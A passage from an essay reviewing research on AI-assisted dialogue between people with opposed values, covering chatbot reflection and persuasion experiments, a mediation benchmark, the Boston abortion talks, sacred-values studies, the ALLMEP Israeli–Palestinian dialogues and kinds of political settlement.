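The researchers scored the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages on such things as how well people justify their claims, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they try to build consensus. Discussions after the chatbot scored higher than those after the video (*d* = 0.31) and those after solitary writing (*d* = 0.27). Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread:

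*d* = (average of one condition − average of the other) / standard deviation.

The chatbot groups scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups (*d* = 0.31), a small to moderate effect. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had made no difference. The effect was larger (*d* = 0.38) in groups whose members disagreed at the start, while groups without opposing views showed no clear benefit.

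The same AI model, Google's Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and had people check a sample of 108 messages, which makes such a bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear which aspect of the discussions improved, because the gains over the video groups in justification, respect for counterarguments and consensus-building were each too uncertain to establish separately.

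Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone, and a better understanding of opponents' reasons than those who had written alone or watched the video. Most of these differences disappeared once everyone had talked to real opponents. Chatbot users changed their opinions earlier, but by the end the average change was almost the same in all three conditions, at 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Writing alone left people with somewhat more extreme views before the discussion than watching the video did.

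The reports of better understanding may be unreliable because the chatbot asked people to imagine the other side's reasons without supplying any. Someone who thinks that religious opponents of assisted dying don't care about pain could imagine their reasoning in detail and get it wrong. The discussion that follows may correct the mistake, so this preparation seems most useful when people also talk with their opponents.

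### Practising against an opposing view

CONSIDER, the prototype by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues for radical moral disagreements, does supply an opposing view. A session has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic, such as abortion or war, and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An AI model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
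3. Another model writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values, commitments the opponent won't give up and a main reason for rejecting the user's view.
4. A model argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which value should come first.
5. Further models analyse the transcript and report where the sides agreed and disagreed, which moral concerns came up, and how much "epistemic humility" the user showed.

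Fixing the opponent's profile in advance is meant to stop the model from drifting towards the user's opinion or just contradicting whatever the user says. If the user believes that the decision to die belongs to the dying person, the profile might state that nobody may intentionally end an innocent life. The model should then keep that position even after the user offers stronger safeguards.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want users to understand their own values and how they conflict with the opponent's, whether or not anyone changes their mind. They take this aim from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, where Mill argues that an opponent may be right or partly right, and that even a mistaken opponent keeps our beliefs from becoming "dead dogma" by making us defend them.

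Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object to chatbots whose designers count movement towards the middle of an opinion scale as success. People with moderate opinions can still hate each other, and a clash of principle may have no midpoint that either side could accept. The objection is weaker for disputes about how long a waiting period should be, where a parliament may need the two sides to move closer together.

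The design has two weaknesses. First, users approve the summary of their own view, but nobody who holds the opposing view approves the opponent's profile. Models' estimates of how much weight conservatives give each value can be wrong, so a user might practise against an opponent whose views few real people hold. Second, the humility score could bring back the goal that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject. It depends partly on how far users acknowledge uncertainty, so someone with a firm, well-considered principle might score low for not wavering.

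Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, such as users treating the session as a contest, adopting the model's wording as their own, or coming to prefer AI opponents to human ones. No controlled trial has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values.

In a similar exercise, reported in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own view, most with a chatbot and 58 in an essay. Defending their own view against the chatbot narrowed the gap in people's feelings towards the two sides more than playing devil's advocate did (*d* = 0.21). People who defended their own view also reported a better grasp of the other side's perspective if they used the chatbot than if they wrote an essay. Among devil's advocates,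 those who used the chatbot reported a worse grasp than those who wrote an essay.

CONSIDER users also defend their own view, so these results are encouraging. But participants who defended their own view in the experiment moved further towards the chatbot's position than essay writers did. Such a tool may therefore change opinions even if its designers don't want it to. The chatbot also did not make people more politically tolerant, and participants who defended their own view ended up less supportive of democratic norms than the essay writers.

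*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment with 203 people in which arguing the opposite side reduced hostility over the issue, both in writing and in a debate. The reduction from writing faded, but the reduction from debate was still there about two weeks later.

*Synthetic Contact* provides the clearest evidence of better understanding because it compared people's guesses with real opponents' answers. After ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical opponent, partisans' guesses about the other party's environmental views were 0.39 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale. Democrats improved most. The chatbot playing a Republican was 0.61 standard deviations more hostile to green products than real Republicans, but Democrats' initial guesses were off by more than twice as much, so an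 inaccurate chatbot could still improve them. However, this part of the research had no control group, and guessing an average answer about green products is easier than explaining why someone gives it.

Talking to the chatbot also made people warmer towards the other side. In one experiment, Democrats who talked to a "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for Democrats who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. In a later experiment, most of the gain had disappeared after a week. When researchers offered participants a choice between a real conversation with an opponent and a few minutes of thinking about death, 67% of those who had talked to a chatbot opponent chose the conversation, against 61% of the others. This result gives little support to the worry that AI opponents will replace real ones, though months of regular use might have a different effect.

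### When to step in and what to say

A model that mediates a live argument has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for both decisions. It contains 1,661 invented conversations between people from different countries who clash over values. GPT-4o-mini wrote them from scenarios based on the World Values Survey.

To test timing, the researchers gave six models ten-turn conversations in which conflict broke out between the third and eighth turns. The models had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, and the models scored between 11% and 36%. Five of the six usually chose a turn that was too early, apparently because they favoured early turns regardless of what people had said. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made most of the models worse.

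These were older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the scores of three of the smaller models to between 92% and 98%. Developers can therefore remove this weakness, at least in artificial conversations like these, though a real argument may have no single right moment to interrupt.

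The second decision depends on how the speaker sees the difference between the two cultures. Lee and colleagues use a scale by the intercultural communication scholar Milton Bennett. Its first three stages judge everything by the standards of one's own culture. Suppose two colleagues argue about whether one of them should move his elderly mother into a care home:

| Stage | What the other colleague might say | What the mediator should do |
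|---|---|---|
| Denial | "This has nothing to do with culture." | Gently raise curiosity about the cultural difference |
| Defence | "People in your country just abandon their parents." | Stress shared concerns and avoid direct comparisons |
| Minimisation | "Every good family wants the same thing, so of course she should live with you." | Show that what seems universal is the custom of one group |

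"You both want what is best for her" could calm a person at the defence stage, who sees an enemy. It would make things worse with a person at the minimisation stage, who already believes that everyone shares one value and that their own way of honouring it is the normal one. The sentence would confirm this belief, and the son would still look like a bad son. The same problem can arise when a mediator tells both sides of the assisted dying debate that everyone believes in dignity. Each side may think the other has accepted its definition of the word.

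To score the models' interventions, the researchers continued each conversation and had an AI judge place later turns on Bennett's six stages. Without guidance, the models' interventions moved speakers up an average of 0.68 to 1.44 stages over the rest of the conversation. Telling the models what each stage required raised the averages to between 0.74 and 1.54. The benchmark's own interventions averaged 1.64. The speakers were also AI models, so the scores measure what simulated characters said, not what any person came to believe.

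The scale is a bigger problem for political use. Its fourth stage, which the researchers count as success, is to recognise the other view as equally valid. That may be a reasonable goal for customs about elderly parents. But someone who believes that assisted dying is killing can't regard the case for legalising it as equally valid without giving up that belief. Lee and colleagues warn against using the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric. Their score also tracked people's ratings less closely when the question was whether an intervention had helped the speakers understand each other than when it was whether the intervention would lead people to accept the other view. The correlation was 0.37 for understanding and 0.64 for acceptance, where 1 is a perfect match. A political mediator would do better to aim for understanding and let the speakers judge validity.

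### Positions, hostility and understanding

The rewording experiment increased respect for opponents without changing views on guns, but two later experiments by much of the same team had nearly the opposite result. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could change the views of 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 people on the place of teachers' political opinions in schools. GPT-4 used a general message, a message tailored to the person's background and beliefs, a direct argument over several turns, or an interview that drew out the person's own reasons for changing.

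Nearly all of these moved people's views, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring added no clear benefit. But people who moved closer to their opponents on immigration were no more likely to see them as reasonable or worthy of respect. Respect rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about schools. In many of those, GPT-4 argued for tolerance of diversity, so tolerance was part of the message rather than a side effect of agreement.

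One possible reason is that an argument about border spending gives people no new information about those who disagree with them. Someone may accept the argument and still think the other side holds its position out of malice. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that positions and hostility also moved separately after ChatGPT's launch, when online political discussion became more polarised in content but more civil in tone.

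Hostility can also fall for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot and varied its party and its position separately. Conversations reduced polarisation when the chatbot defied expectations, either by disagreeing as a member of the person's own party or by agreeing as a member of the other party. But if few real opponents agree, the second kind of chatbot makes people friendlier by giving them a false picture of the other side.

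Changes in reported feelings may not change behaviour. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, talking to an AI made people see their opponents as morally more similar to themselves, but it didn't make them give opponents more money.

The evidence for each tool therefore depends on the purpose:

| Tool | Positions | Hostility or respect | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording messages | No added change | More respect, but not after three months | Partners felt understood; nobody tested whether they were |
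| AI-guided reflection | Same overall change as without it | Small gain in empathy, mostly gone after discussion | Self-reported gain that faded after discussion |
| CONSIDER | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Defending one's view against a chatbot | Some movement towards the other side | Less hostility straight afterwards | Self-reported gain |
| Chatbot playing a typical opponent | Not a main measure | More warmth, mostly gone in a week | More accurate guesses about opponents |
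| Persuasive AI messages | Moved by 2.5 to 4 points | Weak and inconsistent effects | Untested |
| Live mediation in CC-Mediation | Simulated speakers only | Simulated speakers only | Simulated speakers only |

The last column matters most for translation between values, but it has the weakest evidence. Researchers could strengthen that evidence with little extra work by adding the test of new cases to the end of a chat. Each person would predict the other's answer to a question they hadn't discussed, such as the one about pain relief that may shorten life, and the researchers would compare the prediction with the real answer.

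## Mediated dialogue between committed opponents

Most conversations in the chatbot experiments lasted minutes, and participants could forget the issue afterwards. Leaders of opposing campaigns can't forget it, and their supporters may see meeting the other side as a betrayal. Human mediators have still brought such leaders together, sometimes without asking anyone to compromise.

### Six leaders in Boston

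On 30 December 1994, John Salvi shot and killed the receptionists at two abortion clinics near Boston and wounded five other people. The governor of Massachusetts and Boston's Catholic cardinal called for talks between the two sides of the abortion debate. The following July, the Public Conversations Project, a Boston group that runs dialogues on divisive issues, invited three leaders from each side to four confidential meetings. The six women kept meeting for nearly five and a half years, more than 150 hours in all, before making the talks public.

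The six women wanted to speak openly away from the press, build respect, calm the public argument and make another shooting less likely. They were not seeking common ground or compromise, as Fowler, Gamble and colleagues explained in *Talking with the Enemy* (2001), their joint account for the Boston Globe. Laura Chasin, one of the two facilitators, was a former family therapist. She had started working on public disputes after watching a televised discussion of abortion turn into a screaming match, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tough talk turns to trust*.

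The participants agreed to these rules:

- Use words that everyone accepts or can at least tolerate.
- Don't interrupt, grandstand or make personal attacks.
- Speak for yourself and not for your organisation.
- Don't argue for your cause.
- Keep the meetings secret unless all six agree on how to go public.

Some of the women found the rule against arguing agonising. Frances Hogan, a lawyer who led an anti-abortion group, never stopped hoping that the others would change their minds. The women still challenged one another's ideas, pressing each other to define what they believed, why, and what they still didn't understand. But nobody had to treat a question as an attempt to win, so they could answer candidly.

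### Words that both sides could bear

At the first meeting the women could not agree on what to call each other, and they never settled the matter. Five of them were willing to use each side's own label, "prolife" or "prochoice". Nicki Nichols Gamble, who ran the Planned Parenthood League of Massachusetts, refused to say "prolife" because she considered her own cause prolife too. This angered Barbara Thorp, who directed the Catholic archdiocese's Pro-Life Office and had made herself say "prochoice" out of respect.

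Melissa Kogut, who led the state's main abortion-rights lobby, did use her opponents' label for themselves, and she came to think it was accurate. She decided that they ranked life itself above the quality of life. Knowing this would help her predict their views on other subjects the group discussed, such as euthanasia.

The women also needed a term for what grows in the womb. The pro-choice members rejected "unborn baby" and the pro-life members rejected "fetus", so all six uneasily accepted "human fetus". It keeps the medical noun but adds "human", the quality the pro-life women most wanted the others to acknowledge. The pro-choice women could accept the addition because nobody disputes that the fetus belongs to the human species, and the term leaves open whether it has a right to life.

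In an early session they listed "hot buttons", expressions that made it hard for some of them to think clearly. The pro-choice women listed "murderers" and comparisons with the Holocaust. The pro-life women listed "products of conception" and "termination of pregnancy", because these phrases hide their belief that abortion is killing. A language model asked for neutral wording might well choose "termination of pregnancy" because it sounds clinical and contains no insult, even though the pro-life women had listed it as a hot button.

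Other words caused unexpected trouble. The pro-choice women used "violence" for attacks on clinics, while the pro-life women thought that abortion was violence too. When the six were writing their article, they got stuck on the Declaration of Independence. The pro-life women wanted to cite it in support of their belief in an inalienable right to life. The others objected that it was their document too, and that it promised every person liberty. All six admired the Declaration, so a poll asking whether they did would not have shown this disagreement.

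### What changed and what did not

The talks seem to have affected how the women behaved in public. Hogan said in a radio interview that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder. A year after the shootings, a Globe reporter who knew nothing of the meetings asked whether activists had lowered their voices, and answered with "a qualified yes". In February 1996 Donald Spitz, an activist from Virginia who had praised Salvi's "righteous deed", planned a visit to Boston. Madeline McComish, the president of Massachusetts Citizens for Life, sent him a letter, also signed by Hogan and Thorp, saying he was not welcome. Some of Spitz's allies accused McComish of betraying the cause, but Spitz didn't come.

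The pro-life leaders also warned Gamble whenever they heard of a possible physical threat. She wrote that it moved her to know that people on the other side cared about her safety.

All six women became firmer in their views on abortion. They concluded that their differences reflected "two world views that are irreconcilable", and the article prints a separate statement of belief from each side. The pro-life women begin from one universal truth, while the pro-choice women deny that any single, universal truth determines moral decisions. They disagreed about what a moral answer would look like as well as about abortion, which makes the dispute deep in Fogelin's sense. McComish took two years to accept this. "I realized we were never going to agree," she recalls in a documentary quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons of Boston's secret abortion talks* (2022), and she came to see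 the purpose as listening. Hogan later said "There is no common ground" in the National Catholic Reporter's *Reducing angry rhetoric helped abortion dialogue*, though she still thought the talks were helpful.

Most of this evidence comes from the participants. It is strongest where outsiders could check it, as with the letter to Spitz and the women's language in interviews, but even in those cases the talks may not have been the cause. The murders had shocked both movements, and prominent people were already asking for restraint. Spitz may have had other reasons to stay away. Leaders who agree to such meetings are also unlikely to be typical of their movements.

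Still, the case is a good example of hostility falling while positions harden, which a measure of movement towards the middle would have missed.

### Sacred values and the price of compromise

The Boston facilitators didn't seek a deal, but many mediators have to, and they usually try to win over a reluctant party by improving the offer. This can go badly wrong when the dispute involves a sacred value, one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods.

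Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with three groups in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Participants judged hypothetical peace deals that would create two states. A random third of each group saw a deal that required a painful compromise. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group judged two sets of deals, and the table shows one set per group.

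| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
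| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The symbolic concessions added nothing material. In the refugees' deal, the West Bank already belonged to the new Palestinian state, so Israel's renunciation brought no extra land. The settlers' deal already stated that Israel would take in no refugees.

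All the participants opposed the compromises, some of them absolutely. Among the settlers, 46% believed that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit to their people. About 80% of the refugees took the same view of the right of return, and 54% of the students treated both that right and Jerusalem as sacred.

The added benefit made settlers and students who did not hold the issue sacred less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as a negotiator would expect. In all three groups, however, offering money or even the promise of a life free of violence made people who did hold the issue sacred angrier at the deal and more supportive of violence against it.

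A symbolic concession generally calmed them. Among students with sacred values, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust (odds ratio 0.518). If 30 in 100 would otherwise have reacted that way, about 18 in 100 would with the concession. Among settlers, the odds of expressing intense support for a violent response were a quarter as high with the concession. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so greater trust in the deal doesn't explain why they were less angry.

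Ginges and colleagues heard the same thing from politicians. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told them in 2006 that talks about the right of return could begin if Israel would "apologize for our tragedy in 1948". A negotiator who assigns a money value to every item would struggle to explain why these talks should depend on an apology.

### Replications and challenges

Much of the same team later found partial evidence of the effect in Iran. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. For the 14% who thought Iran should never stop its programme, whatever the benefits, adding $40 billion or a threat of sanctions lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. A parallel experiment about nuclear weapons found no such effect,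 but it included only 75 people who held the weapons programme sacred, so it may have been too small to detect one. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* lists further studies in which incentives backfired, mostly by the same circle of researchers. The effect would be more convincing if unconnected teams had found it as often.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock doubts that sacred values are as absolute as their holders claim. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people react with outrage when someone proposes trading a sacred value for a secular good, but often give way once the trade is presented as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most research on public deference to sacred values has involved low stakes, and that deference must decline as the stakes rise because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. The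 disputes in the Israeli and Palestinian experiments were serious, but participants gave up nothing by rejecting a hypothetical deal. The two positions are also closer than they seem, because a tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, and a deal in which both sides renounce something sacred can look like such a trade-off.

A large survey reported in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) suggests there is more room for bargaining. In the spring of 2022, 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis ranked possible peace deals. Each deal either changed or kept the present arrangement on each of eight issues, such as settlements, prisoners and water, giving 256 possible deals. The researchers estimated that 55 of these were better than the status quo for both publics on average. But the calculation treats the value of a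 deal as the sum of the values of its parts, so a gain on one issue can always make up for a loss on another. It therefore assumes away the refusals that Ginges and colleagues found. The averages also hide disagreement within each public, and a quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw.

Consistent with both studies, all 55 deals included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, which gives Israelis neither land nor money. Other experiments suggest that such gestures matter. Hameiri and Nadler, in *Looking Backward to Move Forward*, found that Israeli Jews and Palestinians were more willing to make concessions when they learned that the other side acknowledged their people's suffering. Assouline and Trager (2021), in *Concessions for Concession's Sake*, held the terms of a settlement constant and found that, under some conditions,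 approval depended strongly on whether they described the settlement as a negotiating defeat for one side.

This evidence suggests that searching for trade-offs can backfire, whether the mediator is human or artificial. A model instructed to find a deal acceptable to everyone may treat each refusal as a request for a higher price. In the relief road case, it might raise the families' compensation every time they refused to let the council move the graves, and make them angrier with each offer. A mediator that has identified an objection as absolute can leave payment out of the discussion and ask what painful acknowledgement the other side could make in return.

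In the experiments, symbolic concessions reduced anger and support for violence, but that falls short of agreement to the deal. An apology for 1948 would also have to come from Israel, even if a model drafted it.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024

The Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed strained relations even among Israelis and Palestinians who worked together for peace. Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues used language models in a series of online dialogues with people from both sides. They ran the dialogues for the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

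The organisers began with separate dialogues, because they thought a joint one might collapse and make the division worse. They treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, since some might not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians. The organisers had the Israeli Jews, as the more powerful side, go first, without any encouraging signal from the others. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza followed, and then the Palestinian citizens of Israel.

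In each dialogue, participants typed anonymous answers to questions and voted on one another's answers. The organisers asked about their values, their hopes for the region, what their own side must not do, and what they would not accept from the other side. They then looked for demands by one side that matched limits the other had set for itself. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and the Israeli Jews had independently ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians by their own side. Each side's top three demands had some such match, and the organisers shared the results to build trust before the joint dialogue.

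Konya and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matches were loose. One Palestinian red line ruled out supporting the war and regarding the Israeli army as moral, while the nearest Israeli red line ruled out harming Palestinian civilians. An Israeli who believed that the army did its best to spare civilians could cross the first line and respect the second in a single statement.

### Justifying and explaining

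The project's most useful distinction, between justifying the October 7 attack and explaining it, came from people rather than a model. One of the Israeli Jews' main red lines was "the justification for the attack on October 7". Between dialogues, a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and others with a stake in the process reviewed the results. Some of them strongly objected that if the rule also prevented people from explaining why the attack had happened, Palestinians could hardly discuss the conflict's history.

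The group worked out that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes. Only justifying it was unacceptable, so participants could say "I won't justify this, but an explanation is..." and continue. Hogan had made a similar distinction in Boston when she called abortion killing but not murder. In both cases a speaker gave up one thing the other side found unbearable and kept what they most needed to say.

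GPT-4 was instructed to condense participants' statements while keeping their words, so even a perfect draft would have contained "justification". People noticed the problem only when they considered what the rule would stop them from saying at the next meeting. A current model could probably notice it too if someone asked what each red line might forbid that the other side needs. But the distinction between explanation and justification helped because Israelis and Palestinians accepted it from one another, and listeners still had to trust that a speaker who promised to explain wasn't trying to justify.

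### From raw answers to a joint vote

After each dialogue, the organisers used bridging formulas to select answers with approval across the relevant groups. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then listed the ideas in these answers and wrote a clear version of each, keeping participants' own words where it could. Native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic had compared several ways of instructing the model in a blind test, and always preferred the output when the instructions and examples were in their own language.

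Local language experts checked the model's drafts against the original answers, and representatives of all sides reviewed the wording before the vote. Every participant then voted on every statement, and no software filled in missing votes. The vote was a safeguard because a draft that misstated what people meant would still have needed their approval. However, it couldn't restore an idea that the selection or drafting had left out.

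About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue, in Hebrew, Arabic and English. It produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region, and at least 84% of the participants on every side agreed with each one.

| Statement, in short | Addressed to | Approval on the least favourable side |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
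| Include civil society in peace talks | Leaders | 94% |
| Set up an international fund for a long-term solution | Leaders | 93% |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | Leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| Cease fire at once and release all hostages | Leaders | 92% |
| Press governments to stop fighting and negotiate | Residents | 92% |
| Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |
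| Recognise the trauma of both sides | Leaders | 90% |
| Demand an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |

Participants also ranked the statements. A first place earned 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on, and the organisers averaged the three sides' results so that a larger side had no more influence. Among the demands to leaders, the ceasefire and hostage release scored 0.88, and the next highest score was 0.33. Averaged across the sides, at least 76% of first places went to the ceasefire and hostage release, because anyone who didn't rank it first gave it at most 1/2 a point (0.76 + 0.24 × 1/2 = 0.88).

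### How much the agreement shows

All the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and Konya and colleagues state that the results don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War* (Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports much less conciliatory views from interviews with 500 people in Gaza in January 2025. Asked which solution was both acceptable and realistic, 47% chose one that dissolved Israel and 20% chose two states on the 1967 borders. The more people were prepared to sacrifice for values such as the right of return, the less willing they were to make peace. Restoring some trust between people who already wanted peace was an achievement during a war, but the ALLMEP project did not test whether the method works between opponents with views like these.

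The statements also avoid the disputes that Ginges and colleagues found to be sacred. None of the ten mentions Jerusalem, final borders or the return of refugees. Participants may have discussed these subjects, since the organisers published only results that had helped the joint dialogue or were meant for outside use. The organisers also kept each side's figures private because they feared that somebody might use them to stir up division. This was probably prudent, but it means readers cannot see what the participants disagreed about.

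The separate dialogues produced the shared values of peace, equality and human life, and the shared hopes of independence, safety and prosperity. The organisers chose these headings to cover quite different statements. Under "independence", the Israeli Jews wanted two democratic countries with security and economic cooperation. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza wanted an independent Palestinian state, and their statement did not mention security cooperation. The joint statements call for condemning violence without specifying whether that includes an army operation or armed resistance to occupation. The women in Boston disagreed over the same word. The most pointed statement, on occupation and settlements, had the lowest minimum approval. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging methods may favour bland statements over ones concrete enough for a peace agreement.

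Some of the demands were also easy for these participants to support. The organisers had chosen the topics by asking what ALLMEP and its members could act on. An international fund and a place for civil society at peace talks would both help the participants' own organisations.

Konya and colleagues intended the project as practical help, not an experiment, so it had no control group. Without one, nobody can tell whether the language model made any difference, or whether the same people would have approved a similar list after a few meetings with a good human drafter. Many participants had doubted at the start that a constructive joint dialogue was possible, so even obvious agreement may have surprised them.

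### What followed

The five demands became a joint letter, which ALLMEP could use in its briefings and advocacy. The project continued under the name AI Pulse. *A Letter from ALLMEP Founder & President Avi Meyerstein* credits it with helping the field find wide agreement on its shared values and goals. The project's page for the Paris Peace Forum (2025) describes a new phase with the Israeli public, which found openness to a package that includes both normal relations with the region and recognition of a Palestinian state. The page also announces plans for the first online survey panel in Palestine. Surveying the wider public on both sides would address the project's biggest weakness, but it would not by itself create a dialogue between them.

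In June 2026 two of the demands came closer to being met. ALLMEP's *The journey to the International Fund* (2026) announced the launch of an international fund. The same week, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders met in Paris to prepare recommendations for the G7 summit, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call for the Two-State Solution* (2026). The AI process deserves little credit for the fund, because ALLMEP had worked towards it for two decades. The letter may have helped by showing that members on every side wanted the fund.

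### What the model did and what people did

The model's main contribution was speed. Konya and colleagues estimate that several parties can take months to agree on politically sensitive wording, whereas the step with the model took a few hours. Each round could therefore finish in a few weeks, which made four rounds practical. Machine translation let people read one another's answers during the live dialogue, though nobody had time to check the translations before participants voted on them. Better models have since made translation errors rarer, and they could also do more of the first review by flagging words like "justification".

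Participants in 2024 had some reason to trust the process because a network they belonged to ran it, and because Israelis and Palestinians jointly reviewed the questions, drafts and results. In Boston, trust grew from what the women did for each other at some personal sacrifice. Hogan and Thorp attended the memorial service for the two receptionists a year after the murders, in a synagogue full of their opponents. A model could have passed on the warnings that Gamble received, but they mattered to her because of who sent them. Anonymity made it safer to be honest in the 2024 dialogues, but it also prevented participants from building this kind of relationship through them.

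Confidentiality also worked differently. The Boston talks stayed secret because the six participants and their facilitators kept their word, although any of them could have damaged the others by talking to a reporter. In 2024, participants' words passed through a dialogue platform, OpenAI's models and Google's translation service. Organisers can reduce this exposure by running a model on their own computers, but someone still has to decide who may read the transcripts, and participants have to believe that no one else will.

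Timing depended on events outside the room. After their fourth meeting, the Boston group decided to continue until the first anniversary of the shootings, when they feared tensions would rise. They then kept meeting because Salvi's trial was approaching. The organisers in 2024 had to judge when each side was ready to hear from the others. Models can learn from examples when to interrupt an argument, but judging readiness is a different skill. A model with access to the news could suggest a date, but it would have little information about a participant's quarrel with her board unless she told it.

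Someone also has to answer for mistakes. If a mistranslated statement had gone out under the peacebuilders' names, members could have demanded an explanation from ALLMEP's staff, and a Palestinian member could have faced questions at home about why she had signed it. The mistake would have had no consequences for the model, and although its makers might have fixed the fault later, the member would have needed someone to correct the record that day.

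## Agreeing on what to do while values stay opposed

British MPs were able to decide the law on assisted dying by a vote, at least for now, without first coming to understand one another. Opponents can also reach a settlement without anyone translating one side's values for the other. Each side needs to know what the other will accept, which is often easier to find out than why they will accept it.

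### Five kinds of settlement

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a family dinner to distinguish consensus from compromise. Family members who disagree over whether to eat chicken, beef or lamb can reach a consensus that dinner should include meat. They compromise if they eat chicken tonight and leave the beef and lamb for another day. Political theorists add three more kinds of settlement.

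| Settlement | How it works | Political example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Everyone supports the same thing | Both sides of the assisted dying debate back more money for hospices |
| Compromise | Each side accepts less than it wanted because having no deal would be worse | Parties that want a retirement age of 65 and 69 settle on 67 |
| Modus vivendi | Each side keeps a truce only while the balance of power makes breaking it unwise | Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerate each other while neither can win |
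| Overlapping consensus | People with opposed outlooks support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons of their own | A Catholic defends freedom of worship because faith must be free, and an atheist because people should run their own lives |
| Incompletely theorised agreement | People accept a rule or decision without agreeing on the theory behind it | Legislators protect a rare plant, some out of duty to nature and others because it might yield a medicine |

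Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, distinguished a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus by asking whether each side would keep to the arrangement if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants believed that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, a side that gained power would continue to support the arrangement. Rawls did not think every society could achieve such a consensus.

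The same people can have both kinds of settlement at once. Each side in the assisted dying debate accepts the present law only until it can win a vote to change or entrench it. But most MPs would presumably keep parliamentary votes even if their side had a permanent majority.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of incompletely theorised agreements. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the example of seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission who had to set guidelines for punishing federal crimes. They could not agree on how much punishment each crime deserved, and they lacked the evidence to base sentences on deterrence. They gave up on theory and started from the average sentences that judges had already passed. Sunstein admits that agreement does not guarantee a good result, and that this approach may have built old prejudices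 into the guidelines.

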